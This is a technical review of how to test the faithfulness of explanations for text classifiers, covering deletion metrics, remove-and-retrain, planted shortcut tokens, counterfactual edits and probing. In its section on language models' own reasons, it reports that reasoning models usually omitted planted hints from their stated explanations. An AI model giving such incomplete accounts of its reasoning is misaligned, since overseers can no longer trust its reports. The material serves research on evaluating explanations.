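Deletion tests can contradict one another, just as attributions can. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) gives an example in which a sentiment classifier labels the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked first of four by the number of words that had to be deleted to flip the label, but last by sufficiency. Occlusion's explanation had the opposite ranks.

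To compare the metrics, they defined diagnosticity. If u and v are two explanations of the same prediction, the diagnosticity of a metric F is

D(F) = P( F prefers u to v | u is more faithful than v )

It is hard to find pairs of attributions, u and v, in which u is known to be more faithful. Chan and colleagues took u from LIME, occlusion or a gradient method, and made v by giving every token a random score. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of dataset and classifier. Guessing at random which attribution is more faithful would be right 50% of the time.

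| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Classifier runs per AG News story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does deleting the top word flip the label? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |
| Share of words deleted before the label flips | 67.6% | 64.0% | 30.0 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Correlation of scores with single-word deletions | 66.9% | 71.0% | 47.7 |
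| Monotonicity (correlation as words return one by one) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 47.7 |

The diagnosticity figures are averages over AG News and two sets of film reviews. The CNN is a small network that looks at short sequences of words. The top-word metric falls far below 50% because deleting one word seldom changes the label, so both explanations usually score equally badly. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they had the highest averages and needed only five runs of the classifier. Monotonicity averaged almost as high, but it needs one run per token, or about 193 for a long film review.

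A metric could rate explanations above random scores and still rank LIME and integrated gradients in the wrong order, which is the comparison most users need. Even comprehensiveness rated random scores at least as highly as the explanation in almost a quarter of the pairs, and the experiment can't show whether the metric or the explanation was at fault. Chan and colleagues prove that their estimate is off by at most the probability that a random explanation really is the better one. This bound is useful only if that probability is small, and they argue that it is small but don't measure it.

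### Deleted words and unnatural text

Removing "striker", "penalty" and "goalkeeper" from a football report leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training data. The probability of Sports may have fallen because the text had become strange, whether or not those words mattered. If deleting three random words lowers it from 0.90 to 0.60, some of the 0.55 drop for the top three words probably comes from damage that any deletion would do. Comparing with random deletions corrects for part of this, but random choices often land on "the" or "of", and losing those may harm a sentence less than losing its nouns.

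Replacing the words with a mask marker doesn't solve the problem. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, point out that networks such as BERT are usually pre-trained with only 12% or 15% of tokens masked, while deletion tests can mask anything up to the whole text. Fine-tuning on complete articles may then make the network lose any ability to handle the marker. The objection applies especially to sufficiency, since three isolated words look even less like a news story than a story with three gaps does.

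Chan and colleagues' diagnosticity scores can't rule out the problem, because an attribution that finds the words whose deletion most disrupts the classifier's output would also beat random scores. Two of the methods they use to produce "faithful" explanations, LIME and occlusion, also work by removing words.

### Retraining after removal

One way to keep unfamiliar gaps from distorting the check is to retrain the classifier on masked texts. Hooker and colleagues proposed this for images in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"), and Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted it to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They mask the top-ranked 10% of tokens throughout the dataset, train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its performance. They repeat this at 20%, 30% and so on, and then do the same with randomly chosen tokens. If the attribution found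 words that matter, performance should fall faster than under random masking. The unfamiliarity of the gaps can't easily explain the difference, because each new classifier has learned from texts with the same share of gaps.

Redundant words make the original version of ROAR unreliable. Take the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier may rely on "great" and ignore "liked", so a faithful attribution will rank only "great" highly. After "great" is masked, the retrained classifier learns to use "liked" and performs as well as before, which makes the attribution look useless. Madsen and colleagues propose Recursive ROAR, which recalculates the attribution after every round, so "liked" now gets a high score and is masked in the next round.

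They summarise the result as one number, the area between the random curve and the attribution's curve, divided by the largest area possible:

RACU = Σ Δx · (random − attribution) / Σ Δx · (random − floor)

Here Δx is the step in the share of masked tokens, each bracket is the average gap over that step, and the floor is the performance with all tokens masked. Suppose accuracy is 0.90 with no masking and 0.25 with full masking. With 50% of tokens masked, accuracy is 0.70 if they were selected at random and 0.45 if they were selected using the attribution. The numerator is then 0.125 and the denominator is 0.3875, so the score is about 32%. A score of zero or less means the attribution did no better than random masking.

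The scores varied a lot between classifiers. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, integrated gradients scored 56.7% for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, but −13.9% for an LSTM. For film reviews, the plain gradient scored 25.4% for RoBERTa and 3.1% for the LSTM. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible and that users have to measure faithfulness for their own model and task. They also found that performance usually dropped most over the first 10% or 20% of tokens masked, so the order of the top few words deserves more attention than the order of the rest.

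A serious drawback of retraining is that the test no longer runs on the original classifier. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that their method evaluates an architecture rather than a specific trained model. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. With ten levels of masking and five repeats, testing a single attribution method on a single dataset can take 50 training runs. Slow methods such as SHAP are impractical because every run needs new attribution scores for the whole dataset.

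Masking can leak the label, too. If an attribution marks "bad" as evidence for a negative review, the next round masks "bad" in negative reviews. The retrained classifier can then learn that "bad", where it remains, suggests a positive review. This raises performance and makes the attribution look worse than it is. Madsen and colleagues argue that the leak can't make an attribution look better, so a high score is at least believable.

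### Classifiers trained to accept masked text

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar avoid repeated training by fine-tuning the classifier on both complete and masked texts. They leave half of each batch complete. For each text in the other half, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of its tokens at random. Because the classifier is trained on texts with any share of their tokens masked, a deletion test can run on the same classifier that its owner will use.

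Madsen and colleagues also check whether the masked texts look familiar to the classifier. They record how the values inside the network are distributed for validation texts with random masking, then calculate how likely the values for the test texts would be if those texts came from the same distribution. A very low probability is a warning that the deletion test is unreliable. They acknowledge that a high probability doesn't prove the test is reliable, because a statistical test can fail to detect a difference that exists.

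They applied this to RoBERTa on 16 datasets with nine ways of scoring words. Methods that score words by masking them, such as occlusion, became consistently more faithful and generally did better than gradient methods. This suggests that occlusion does poorly elsewhere partly because it has to query the classifier on strange texts, and that removing a word and measuring the change is a sound approach.

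Because the test takes little compute, a program can also search for the masking order that lowers performance fastest and present it as the explanation. That order is bound to score well because the program chose it for its score, so the test is no longer an independent check on it. The larger limit is that the classifier has to be trained in this way, which is easy for a developer about to fine-tune a network but impossible for an auditor examining a finished product.

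### Planted shortcuts

A test with a known answer doesn't depend on deletion. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted artificial tokens into real texts and let these tokens determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- a single token, where one marker means label 0 and another means label 1;
- a token in context, where the marker counts only if another special token is also present;
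- an ordered pair, where both markers are present and the one that comes first decides.

The context and ordered-pair versions imitate shortcuts that classifiers learn in practice. In film reviews, for example, BERT can learn to rely on phrases such as "3 out of 10", in which "3" alone is weak evidence of the reviewer's verdict.

Each altered dataset was 20% larger than the original, and the extra texts contained the shortcut. To check that the classifiers used it, Bastings and colleagues tested them on texts where only the shortcut predicted the label. Classifiers trained on the altered data averaged 99.9% accuracy, while those trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. The planted tokens must therefore have determined the labels that the first group predicted. An attribution's score is its precision, the share of its top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut. This is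 measured on the top token for the simplest kind of shortcut and on the top two for the others.

The table gives the lowest and highest precision over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, for good settings of LIME and integrated gradients.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the slope vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean of the slopes | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
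| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The method in the top row did surprisingly well for BERT, finding the shortcut almost perfectly. It scores a token by taking the slopes for all the numbers in the token's embedding and calculating the square root of the sum of their squares. This doesn't address the flattening problem that integrated gradients were designed to solve, and the score doesn't show whether a token counts for or against a label. Taking the mean of the same slopes gave poor results, probably because positive and negative slopes cancel. A user who sees only "gradient attribution" in a report can't tell which version produced the scores.

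An attribution method can find easy shortcuts and still do poorly on harder ones. For the LSTM, gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, but its precision fell to 0.35 on long film reviews when the shortcut depended on a second token appearing with the marker.

LIME, which needs only queries to the classifier, never came first by much, but it never did very badly with either network. It did better with 1,000 altered texts than with 100, and gained little from 3,000. It also did better when Bastings and colleagues replaced words with the "unknown word" token than with BERT's mask token, and deleting words was worse on average than either. They suspect this is because BERT had learned during fine-tuning how to handle unknown words but not masks. If so, unnatural inputs harm the attributions as well as the tests of them. Someone who queries a classifier through an API may be unable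 to insert either token and may have to delete words instead.

Planted shortcuts show whether a method can find one or two decisive tokens, but ordinary predictions may depend on many weak clues. Madsen and colleagues object that a network may behave quite differently on texts with a shortcut than on texts without one. Bastings and colleagues tested only English texts with two possible labels and used one training run per classifier. Planted shortcuts are still close to the right test for a developer who suspects that the news classifier depends on the SPACE.com tag.

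### Comparisons across classifiers, 2019 to 2025

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, made a broader comparison, with three architectures (a CNN, an LSTM and BERT) and three tasks. They measured five properties:

- agreement with words that people had marked as important;
- whether the scores reveal how confident the classifier is;
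- faithfulness, from the fall in performance as they masked 0% to 100% of the tokens;
- whether classifiers with similar activations on a text give similar explanations for it;
- whether one classifier gives similar explanations for texts that produce similar activations.

When scores were averaged over these properties, a gradient method came first in seven of the nine combinations of architecture and task, and LIME in the other two. Occlusion and its relatives did worst overall. The way of combining slopes mattered here too. For BERT on the sentence-pair task, gradient times input averaged 0.796 when the researchers took the length of each token's vector and 0.364 when they took the mean. The standard definition of gradient times input adds up the products, which ranks the tokens exactly as the mean does, so it is the weaker version here, as it was for BERT in the shortcut test.

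The overall average mixes plausibility with faithfulness, because agreement with people is one of its five parts. Gradient methods also did best on the faithfulness measure alone, but that measure masks words without retraining. DeYoung and colleagues had found nearly the opposite a year earlier. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness than simple gradients in all five of their BERT-based comparisons, one of which used the same sentence-pair dataset. The studies differed in how they removed words, how they combined slopes and whether they measured probabilities or correct labels. These choices seem to matter as much as the choice of attribution method.

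In May 2025, Dhaini and colleagues replaced comprehensiveness and sufficiency in EvalxNLP with "soft" versions, because earlier work had found that the standard ones measure faithfulness inaccurately. The soft versions randomly blank out parts of each token's embedding, with the amount depending on the token's score. This produces unnatural inputs, like the half-strength embeddings in integrated gradients. The toolkit still includes two tests that remove the top-ranked tokens completely, including the masking measure that Atanasova and colleagues used. In a case study of one network on one dataset of film reviews, DeepLIFT, which traces differences in activations back to the input, had the best faithfulness scores, while SHAP agreed best with people.

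These results support some practices more than they support any single method. Anyone with access to the gradients of a BERT-like classifier should include the vector-length version, and anyone who can only query the classifier can reasonably start with LIME. In either case, planting the kind of shortcut they are worried about in a copy of the classifier gives better evidence than a ranking of methods from someone else's dataset. All these comparisons used networks trained for the task, so the results may not carry over to language models that classify by prompt.

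### A language model's own reasons

A user who classifies text by prompting a language model can also prompt it to explain the label. This takes one extra query, while LIME needs hundreds or thousands, and it works even when an API returns only text.

The same kinds of test apply to a model's stated reasons. In a deletion test, the tester asks the model which three words of the comet story led it to Sci/Tech, removes them, and asks for the label again in a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer. If the label doesn't change, the three words weren't necessary, though the story may contain more evidence than the model needs. The tester can also plant a hint in the prompt, much like a planted shortcut, confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether it appears in the stated reasons. In the tests that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, reasoning models usually left the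 hint out. The best attribution methods found planted tokens far more reliably, but the models and tasks were too different for a direct comparison. An omitted hint shows only that the explanation is incomplete, and the reasons the model gave may still have influenced its answer.

Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, found little evidence that such self-explanations describe how a model reached its output. They blame the training, in which models learn what a good explanation looks like from human annotators who can't see how the model works and so can reward only what convinces them. But the same weights produce the label and the explanation, so a model could in principle have access to everything that shaped its decision. Madsen and colleagues knew of no reliable way to make explanations reflect that information, and they knew of only a few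 metrics for particular kinds of self-explanation.

Dhaini and colleagues use language models more cautiously. Their toolkit has a model put the scores from a method such as SHAP into sentences, but doesn't ask for its own explanation of the classifier's label. The sentences are easier to read than the scores, but they can't be more faithful to the classifier.

Free-text reasons are also harder to test than lists of words. If a model's reason is that the comet story "is about astronomy", it isn't obvious which words to delete. Removing "comets" and "planets" leaves "star" and the SPACE.com tag, and removing everything connected with astronomy leaves little of the story. A fair test would need a version of the story that reads naturally and differs only in its subject.

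## Can the effect of a concept be measured without opening the model?

A counterfactual edit is a rewritten text in which one concept changes and the rest stays the same, as far as possible. An example would be a version of the comet story that differs only in its subject. The researcher runs the classifier on both versions and compares the outputs. This requires only queries to the classifier, and the concept can be one that no single word expresses, such as a reviewer's opinion of the service.

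To make a counterfactual here, the researcher first picks the concept to change, and the label may well stay the same. Elsewhere, "counterfactual" often means the smallest edit that changes the label.

### The causal concept effect

Suppose a classifier predicts the star rating of a restaurant review. A researcher rewrites three invented reviews, changing only the opinion of the service from negative to positive.

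| Original | Edited | Stars before | Stars after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent fish, but the waiter ignored us. | Excellent fish, and the waiter looked after us. | 2.9 | 4.5 | +1.6 |
| Cold soup, stale bread and a rude waiter. | Cold soup, stale bread but a charming waiter. | 1.2 | 1.8 | +0.6 |
| Lovely room and good steak, but slow service. | Lovely room and good steak, and quick service. | 3.9 | 4.7 | +0.8 |

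Each individual effect is f(x̃) − f(x), where x̃ is the edited text, and the average is +1.0 star. In general, when concept C changes from c to c′, the causal concept effect is

CaCE = E[ f(X) | do(C = c′) ] − E[ f(X) | do(C = c) ]

and the estimate from n pairs of texts is (1/n) Σ [ f(x̃ᵢ) − f(xᵢ) ]. The "do" means that someone sets the concept to that value, whatever it would otherwise have been. Without edits, the researcher could only compare reviews that happen to praise the service with reviews that happen to criticise it. Suppose these average 4.4 and 2.2 stars. The gap is more than twice the effect, because restaurants with good waiters often have good cooks too, and the classifier also responds to praise for the food.

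Concept effects can also be used to test a language model's explanations of its answers. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) defines these explanations as faithful to the extent that they mention concepts in line with the concepts' measured effects. If faithful explanations often cite astronomy as the reason for an answer, changing the story's subject should change the answer.

### CEBaB

To build *CEBaB*, the Causal Estimation-Based Benchmark, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to edit 2,299 reviews from the restaurant-booking site OpenTable. Each edit was meant to make the opinion of the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or absent. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers labelled each text for the four aspects, and five gave it a star rating. The majority label matched the intended opinion for 99% of the edits, though the writers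 often had to change much of the text to achieve this.

The pairs show how a classifier's responses compare with those of human readers. The classifier here is BERT, fine-tuned to predict the star rating.

| Aspect, from negative to positive | Change in readers' rating | Change in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

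Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, and the order is the same in both. But service has an effect about 45% larger on BERT than on readers, and measuring this difference doesn't require looking inside BERT.

Their main aim was to score explanation methods. Each method estimates how the classifier's five probabilities would change under an edit, and its error is the average distance between the estimated and measured changes. They used three distances, which compare the changes' direction, size, or both. Several methods read the classifier's activations, but the best overall was a simple baseline that doesn't. To estimate the effect of better service on a review with good food and bad service, the baseline picks another original review with good food and good service and treats it as the edited version. Only two other methods did as well on any of the three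 distances.

The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the baseline was given the change it had to predict and predicted labels for all four aspects, while the activation-based methods were given neither. Even so, the activation-based method that removes a concept from the activations tied with the baseline on direction. So the result shows the value of knowing a text's other concepts more than any weakness of activations.

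### Edits written by language models

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, asked ChatGPT to write the edits and scored the results against CEBaB's human edits. Averaged over five classifiers and the three distances, ChatGPT's error was 0.30 when the prompt included three examples. T5, a much smaller model they trained on human edits, had an error of 0.28, which fell to 0.24 when they averaged over ten edits per review. The error was 0.58 for the CEBaB baseline and 0.66 for picking a random review with the intended opinion of the edited aspect.

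They also trained an encoder to find better matches among existing reviews. Its error was 0.52, but matching can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating edits.

The person writing the prompt must decide what else may change with the concept. Gat and colleagues describe a patient whose message mentions a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. A severe cough can cause a sore throat, so an edit that removes the cough may reasonably remove the sore throat too. The loss of taste should stay because it comes from the same disease as the cough, not from the cough itself. To measure only the cough's direct effect, a researcher would keep the sore throat as well. These decisions require a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, and drawing one usually takes a subject expert.

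Edits by language models did much worse in a later benchmark, *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different ground truth. Its reference texts come from an explicit causal model. A program draws values for at least eight concepts, such as a job applicant's gender, education and work experience, and GPT-4o writes a text from them. To make a counterfactual, the program changes one concept, updates the concepts that depend on it, and has GPT-4o write a new text with the same persona and template. The three datasets contain CV statements, patients' descriptions of their symptoms, and interviews with nurses about workplace violence. The texts average more than 300 words.

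| Method | Error (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Matching on predicted concepts, as in CEBaB | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with an encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |

Order-faithfulness measures whether a method ranks two concept changes in the order of their true effects. The language model's edits scored close to the 0.5 or so expected from guessing, so they gave almost no information about the order. Gat and colleagues had proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always rank average effects correctly, but the proof assumes that the edits match true counterfactuals on average.

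Toker and colleagues suggest that language models did well on CEBaB because they make small edits much as people do, so the benchmark favoured methods that imitate human edits. This is plausible, but LIBERTy probably favours matching, because its candidate texts come from the same generator as its reference texts. LIBERTy also measures a different effect. In its CV data, gender affects an applicant's quality only through things like education and work experience, so the reference text for another gender may describe a different career. An auditor who wants to know whether the classifier treats the same career differently under a woman's name needs a small edit that leaves the career unchanged.

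### Edits that change more than the concept

Language models tend to tidy up text they rewrite. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score the answers of language models during training. In one test, GPT-4o rewrote film reviews that began with a vowel so that they began with a consonant, but it also corrected their spelling. The score of one badly misspelt review rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, though the first letter should hardly matter.

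Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice, changing the concept and then changing it back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other:

effect = f(first rewrite, with c′) − f(second rewrite, with c)

Both rewrites of the misspelt review have correct spelling, so the correction cancels out when their scores are compared. Both scored −5.6, which gives an effect of zero. Reber and colleagues prove that the method works if the rewriter makes the same kinds of unwanted change in both directions and those changes add the same amount to the score whatever the value of the concept. The second condition is doubtful for a classifier's probabilities, which flatten out near 0 and 1.

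They also tried the method on a sentiment classifier whose output should barely depend on length. As they made long reviews in the data more likely to be positive, a direct comparison of long and short reviews showed a growing effect of length. Estimates from single rewrites were near zero but drifted as the correlation grew, while those from double rewrites stayed steady. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so cost is not a major obstacle.

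Even a careful edit changes the wording, and a language model may respond to any change of wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed its answer in 14.1%, a difference that chance could easily explain. They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many tokens, to test whether the edit shifts the output more. When they applied this test to an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The same approach found a clear gender bias in models that classify biographies by occupation, so it can detect real effects.

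Yang and colleagues found that comparing probabilities text by text is far more sensitive to a concept's effect than counting changed labels. Anyone who gets only labels from an API will therefore need many more texts to detect the same effect.

The paraphrase comparison matters most when researchers add up the sizes of changes and ignore their signs. In a signed average such as CaCE, random responses to wording mostly cancel out over many texts, though the effects of systematic changes such as corrected spelling don't. Toker and colleagues ignore signs, so wording alone may account for some of the shifts they report from changing race in a CV, which are 0.417 for GPT-4o and 0.715 for a smaller fine-tuned model.

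Researchers can also discard bad edits. Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, relabel all the concepts with a language model after each edit and reject the edit if more than one or two other concepts have changed. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) uses instructions that forbid any other change, even to awkward phrasing. A second model judges each rewrite, and automatic checks reject texts whose length has changed too much. These precautions help, but checking a list of concepts can't catch changes in concepts missing from the list.

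### Texts that nobody would write

The editor in that last method may also declare an edit infeasible, which is sensible because some edits produce nonsense. In one example from Reber and colleagues, a reviewer calls a film the worst and gives it a 2 instead of a 1 out of kindness. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but left the rating alone. The classifier's output on such a text is poor evidence of how it handles real praise.

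Matching avoids this problem by using existing texts, but it needs a suitable one. If reviewers who love the food almost never complain about the service, the closest match to a review that praises the food but criticizes the service may also differ in its opinion of the food. Editing a review can create the missing combination, but the classifier will have seen few texts like it in training.

### Choosing the concepts

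Researchers can only measure the effects of concepts they have named. If nobody suspected that the classifier depended on the SPACE.com tag, editing a news story's subject, tone and length would not reveal it.

Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues try to automate the choice of concepts for language models that classify by prompt. They show the model small batches of texts with the labels it gave them, and ask which concepts distinguish the categories. They keep a concept if, in enough of the texts, the model treats it as evidence for some categories but not all. The model then writes chains of edits, which an algorithm uses to build a causal graph from the concepts to the prediction. Three language models produced similar concepts on synthetic patient descriptions, but different ones on real film reviews.

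This means a person doesn't have to think of every concept, but the same model proposes the concepts, recognises them and writes the edits. If something affects the model's labels but the model can't describe it, it will be missing from the graph. An ordinary fine-tuned classifier can't generate text, so another model would have to propose the concepts, and they might not be the ones the classifier uses.

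According to *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a causal concept-based explanation of a classifier requires a vocabulary of concepts, a causal model of how they influence one another, and a mapping that turns their values into an input. A different vocabulary or causal model can give a different explanation of the same classifier. When the causal model is only partly known, Bjøru and colleagues calculate a range instead of a single number.

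Their measure is the probability of sufficiency, which for a yes-or-no concept C and label ŷ is

PS = P( ŷ = 1 after do(C = 1), given that C = 0 and ŷ = 0 )

This is the chance that, in cases with neither the concept nor the label, adding the concept would have produced the label. If the label for the three restaurant reviews is "four stars or more", better service is enough to produce it for the first and third but not the second, so the estimate is two thirds. An applicant who wants to know whether one change would have altered a decision may find this more useful than an average effect. Bjøru and colleagues demonstrated their framework on photographs of celebrities, so it still needs to be tested on text.

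### Effects without locations

Neuron-concept analysis also depends on a vocabulary of concepts, and both methods could use the same labelled reviews. But edits don't show where in the network the classifier handles a concept. Two classifiers might both add one star when a review is edited to describe better service, even if one has a neuron that responds specifically to opinions of waiters and the other has only neurons that respond to praise of any kind.

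Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues argue that explanations based on neurons and circuits often don't give the people who rely on a model the information they need. That seems right for a rejected job applicant, who wants to know whether gender affected the decision and doesn't need to know which neurons were involved. But a developer who wants to remove the effect of gender without retraining the whole classifier does need to know where in the model to look.

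## What does a probe show about a classifier's internal state?

Researchers have to examine a classifier's activations to find where in it a concept matters, because counterfactual edits can't show this. They usually start by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the activations.

### Building a probe

Suppose the concept is "mentions money" and the network is the news classifier with a last layer of 64 numbers. The network's weights stay fixed, and the researcher trains a logistic regression on the activations of most of several thousand labelled stories:

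P(concept | x) = σ(v · h(x) + b),  where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here v has one weight per neuron and b is a constant, so the probe has 65 numbers. The result is the probe's accuracy on the remaining stories. As Sajjad and colleagues note, probing works only for concepts that somebody has defined and labelled. Some researchers also use the weights in v to rank neurons.

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. Suppose that money comes up in 70% of Business stories and 10% of the stories in each of the other three categories, or 25% overall. A probe that always answers "no" is right 75% of the time. A probe that answers "yes" for every Business story and "no" for the rest is right 85% of the time, and the last layer of a good news classifier almost certainly lets a probe identify Business stories. An accuracy of 85% would not show that the layer encodes anything about money beyond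 its association with Business. One remedy is to train and test the probe on Business stories alone, where always answering "yes" is right 70% of the time.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A powerful probe may also do well because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

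They tested this on ELMo, a network that represents each word as a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding sentence. The real task was to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "bank" might always have tag 17. ELMo can't have learned these tags in training, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

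| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large one can memorise almost any tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably help. Linear probes were the most selective without any tuning, which is a good reason to start with one.

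Hewitt and Liang also probed an untrained network, with random weights on top of ELMo's word embeddings. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on it, against 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. Accuracy alone would have suggested that training taught ELMo's second layer almost nothing about parts of speech.

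*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control task, so the best model for the control task only memorises tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that got 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't contain anything useful for the control task. That assumption is doubtful, because activations that make a word easy to identify also make its random tag easy to learn.

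Concepts that belong to whole texts need a different control. Each news story appears only once, so a probe trained on a random label for each story would learn nothing that applies to new stories. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) has a control that adapts well to whole texts. Its probes predict whether a state from one point in a language model's chain of reasoning can help the model answer correctly. Because position in the chain is a clue to the label, the control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control.

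For the news classifier, the researcher could shuffle the "mentions money" labels among stories in the same category and train a control probe on the shuffled labels. That probe could learn only how common mentions of money are in each category, so its expected accuracy would be at most 85% in the example above. If the real probe gets 93%, the extra eight points come from other information in the activations.

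Selectivity remains a standard check. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it to part-of-speech probes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends it for distinguishing a probe's capacity from what the activations contain.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the activations and labels for every text, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs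 −log₂ p bits, so the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, and pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks.

If 1,000 yes-or-no labels are sent in blocks of 100, 300 and 600, the first block takes 100 bits. A probe that gives each correct label a probability of 0.8 in the second block and 0.9 in the third brings the total to about 288 bits. A probe that learns more slowly, giving only 0.55 in the second block, brings it to about 450 bits, although both probes are equally good by the end. A short description therefore means the probe can learn the concept from few examples.

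Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers. On ELMo's word embeddings, which ignore context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the description length was 302,000 bits for the random tags and only 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs on these embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. In another comparison, accuracy on parts of speech was only slightly higher for a trained ELMo layer (97.8%) than for an untrained one (95.7%), but the description length was 192,000 bits instead of 294,000.

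This makes description length the better measure for comparing layers or networks, but it doesn't remove the problem with Business stories. If the category is easy to read from the activations and Business stories tend to mention money, the "mentions money" labels will compress well for that reason alone.

### Information that the classifier doesn't use

A probe could pass all these checks and still reveal information that has no effect on the label. In the news classifier, the last layer's 64 activations produce four category scores, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between those scores. Four scores have three independent differences, so at most three directions in the 64-dimensional space affect the output. The activations can change along the other 61 or more without changing any probability. A probe can use all 64 dimensions, so it could read "mentions money" perfectly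 from a direction that has no effect on g's output.

Unused information seems to be common in practice. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that networks encode linguistic properties even when their task doesn't require them. A network like BERT also starts any classification task with a great deal of information from its general training.

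### Amnesic probing

Elazar and colleagues test for use by removing the concept from the activations and running the rest of the network. Their removal method is iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear probe, scales the probe's weights v to length 1, and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along v:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

That probe now gets the same input for every text. A new probe may still find the concept in another direction, so INLP repeats the procedure until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the most common label.

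They applied this to BERT's last layer, which has 768 numbers per word, and measured how well BERT could still predict the words of a text. Before any removal, its accuracy was 94%. Because removing any directions can lower accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
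|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

In the last row, a probe can identify the start of a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer, yet removing this information doesn't hurt word prediction. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with importance for the task, though six is a small sample.

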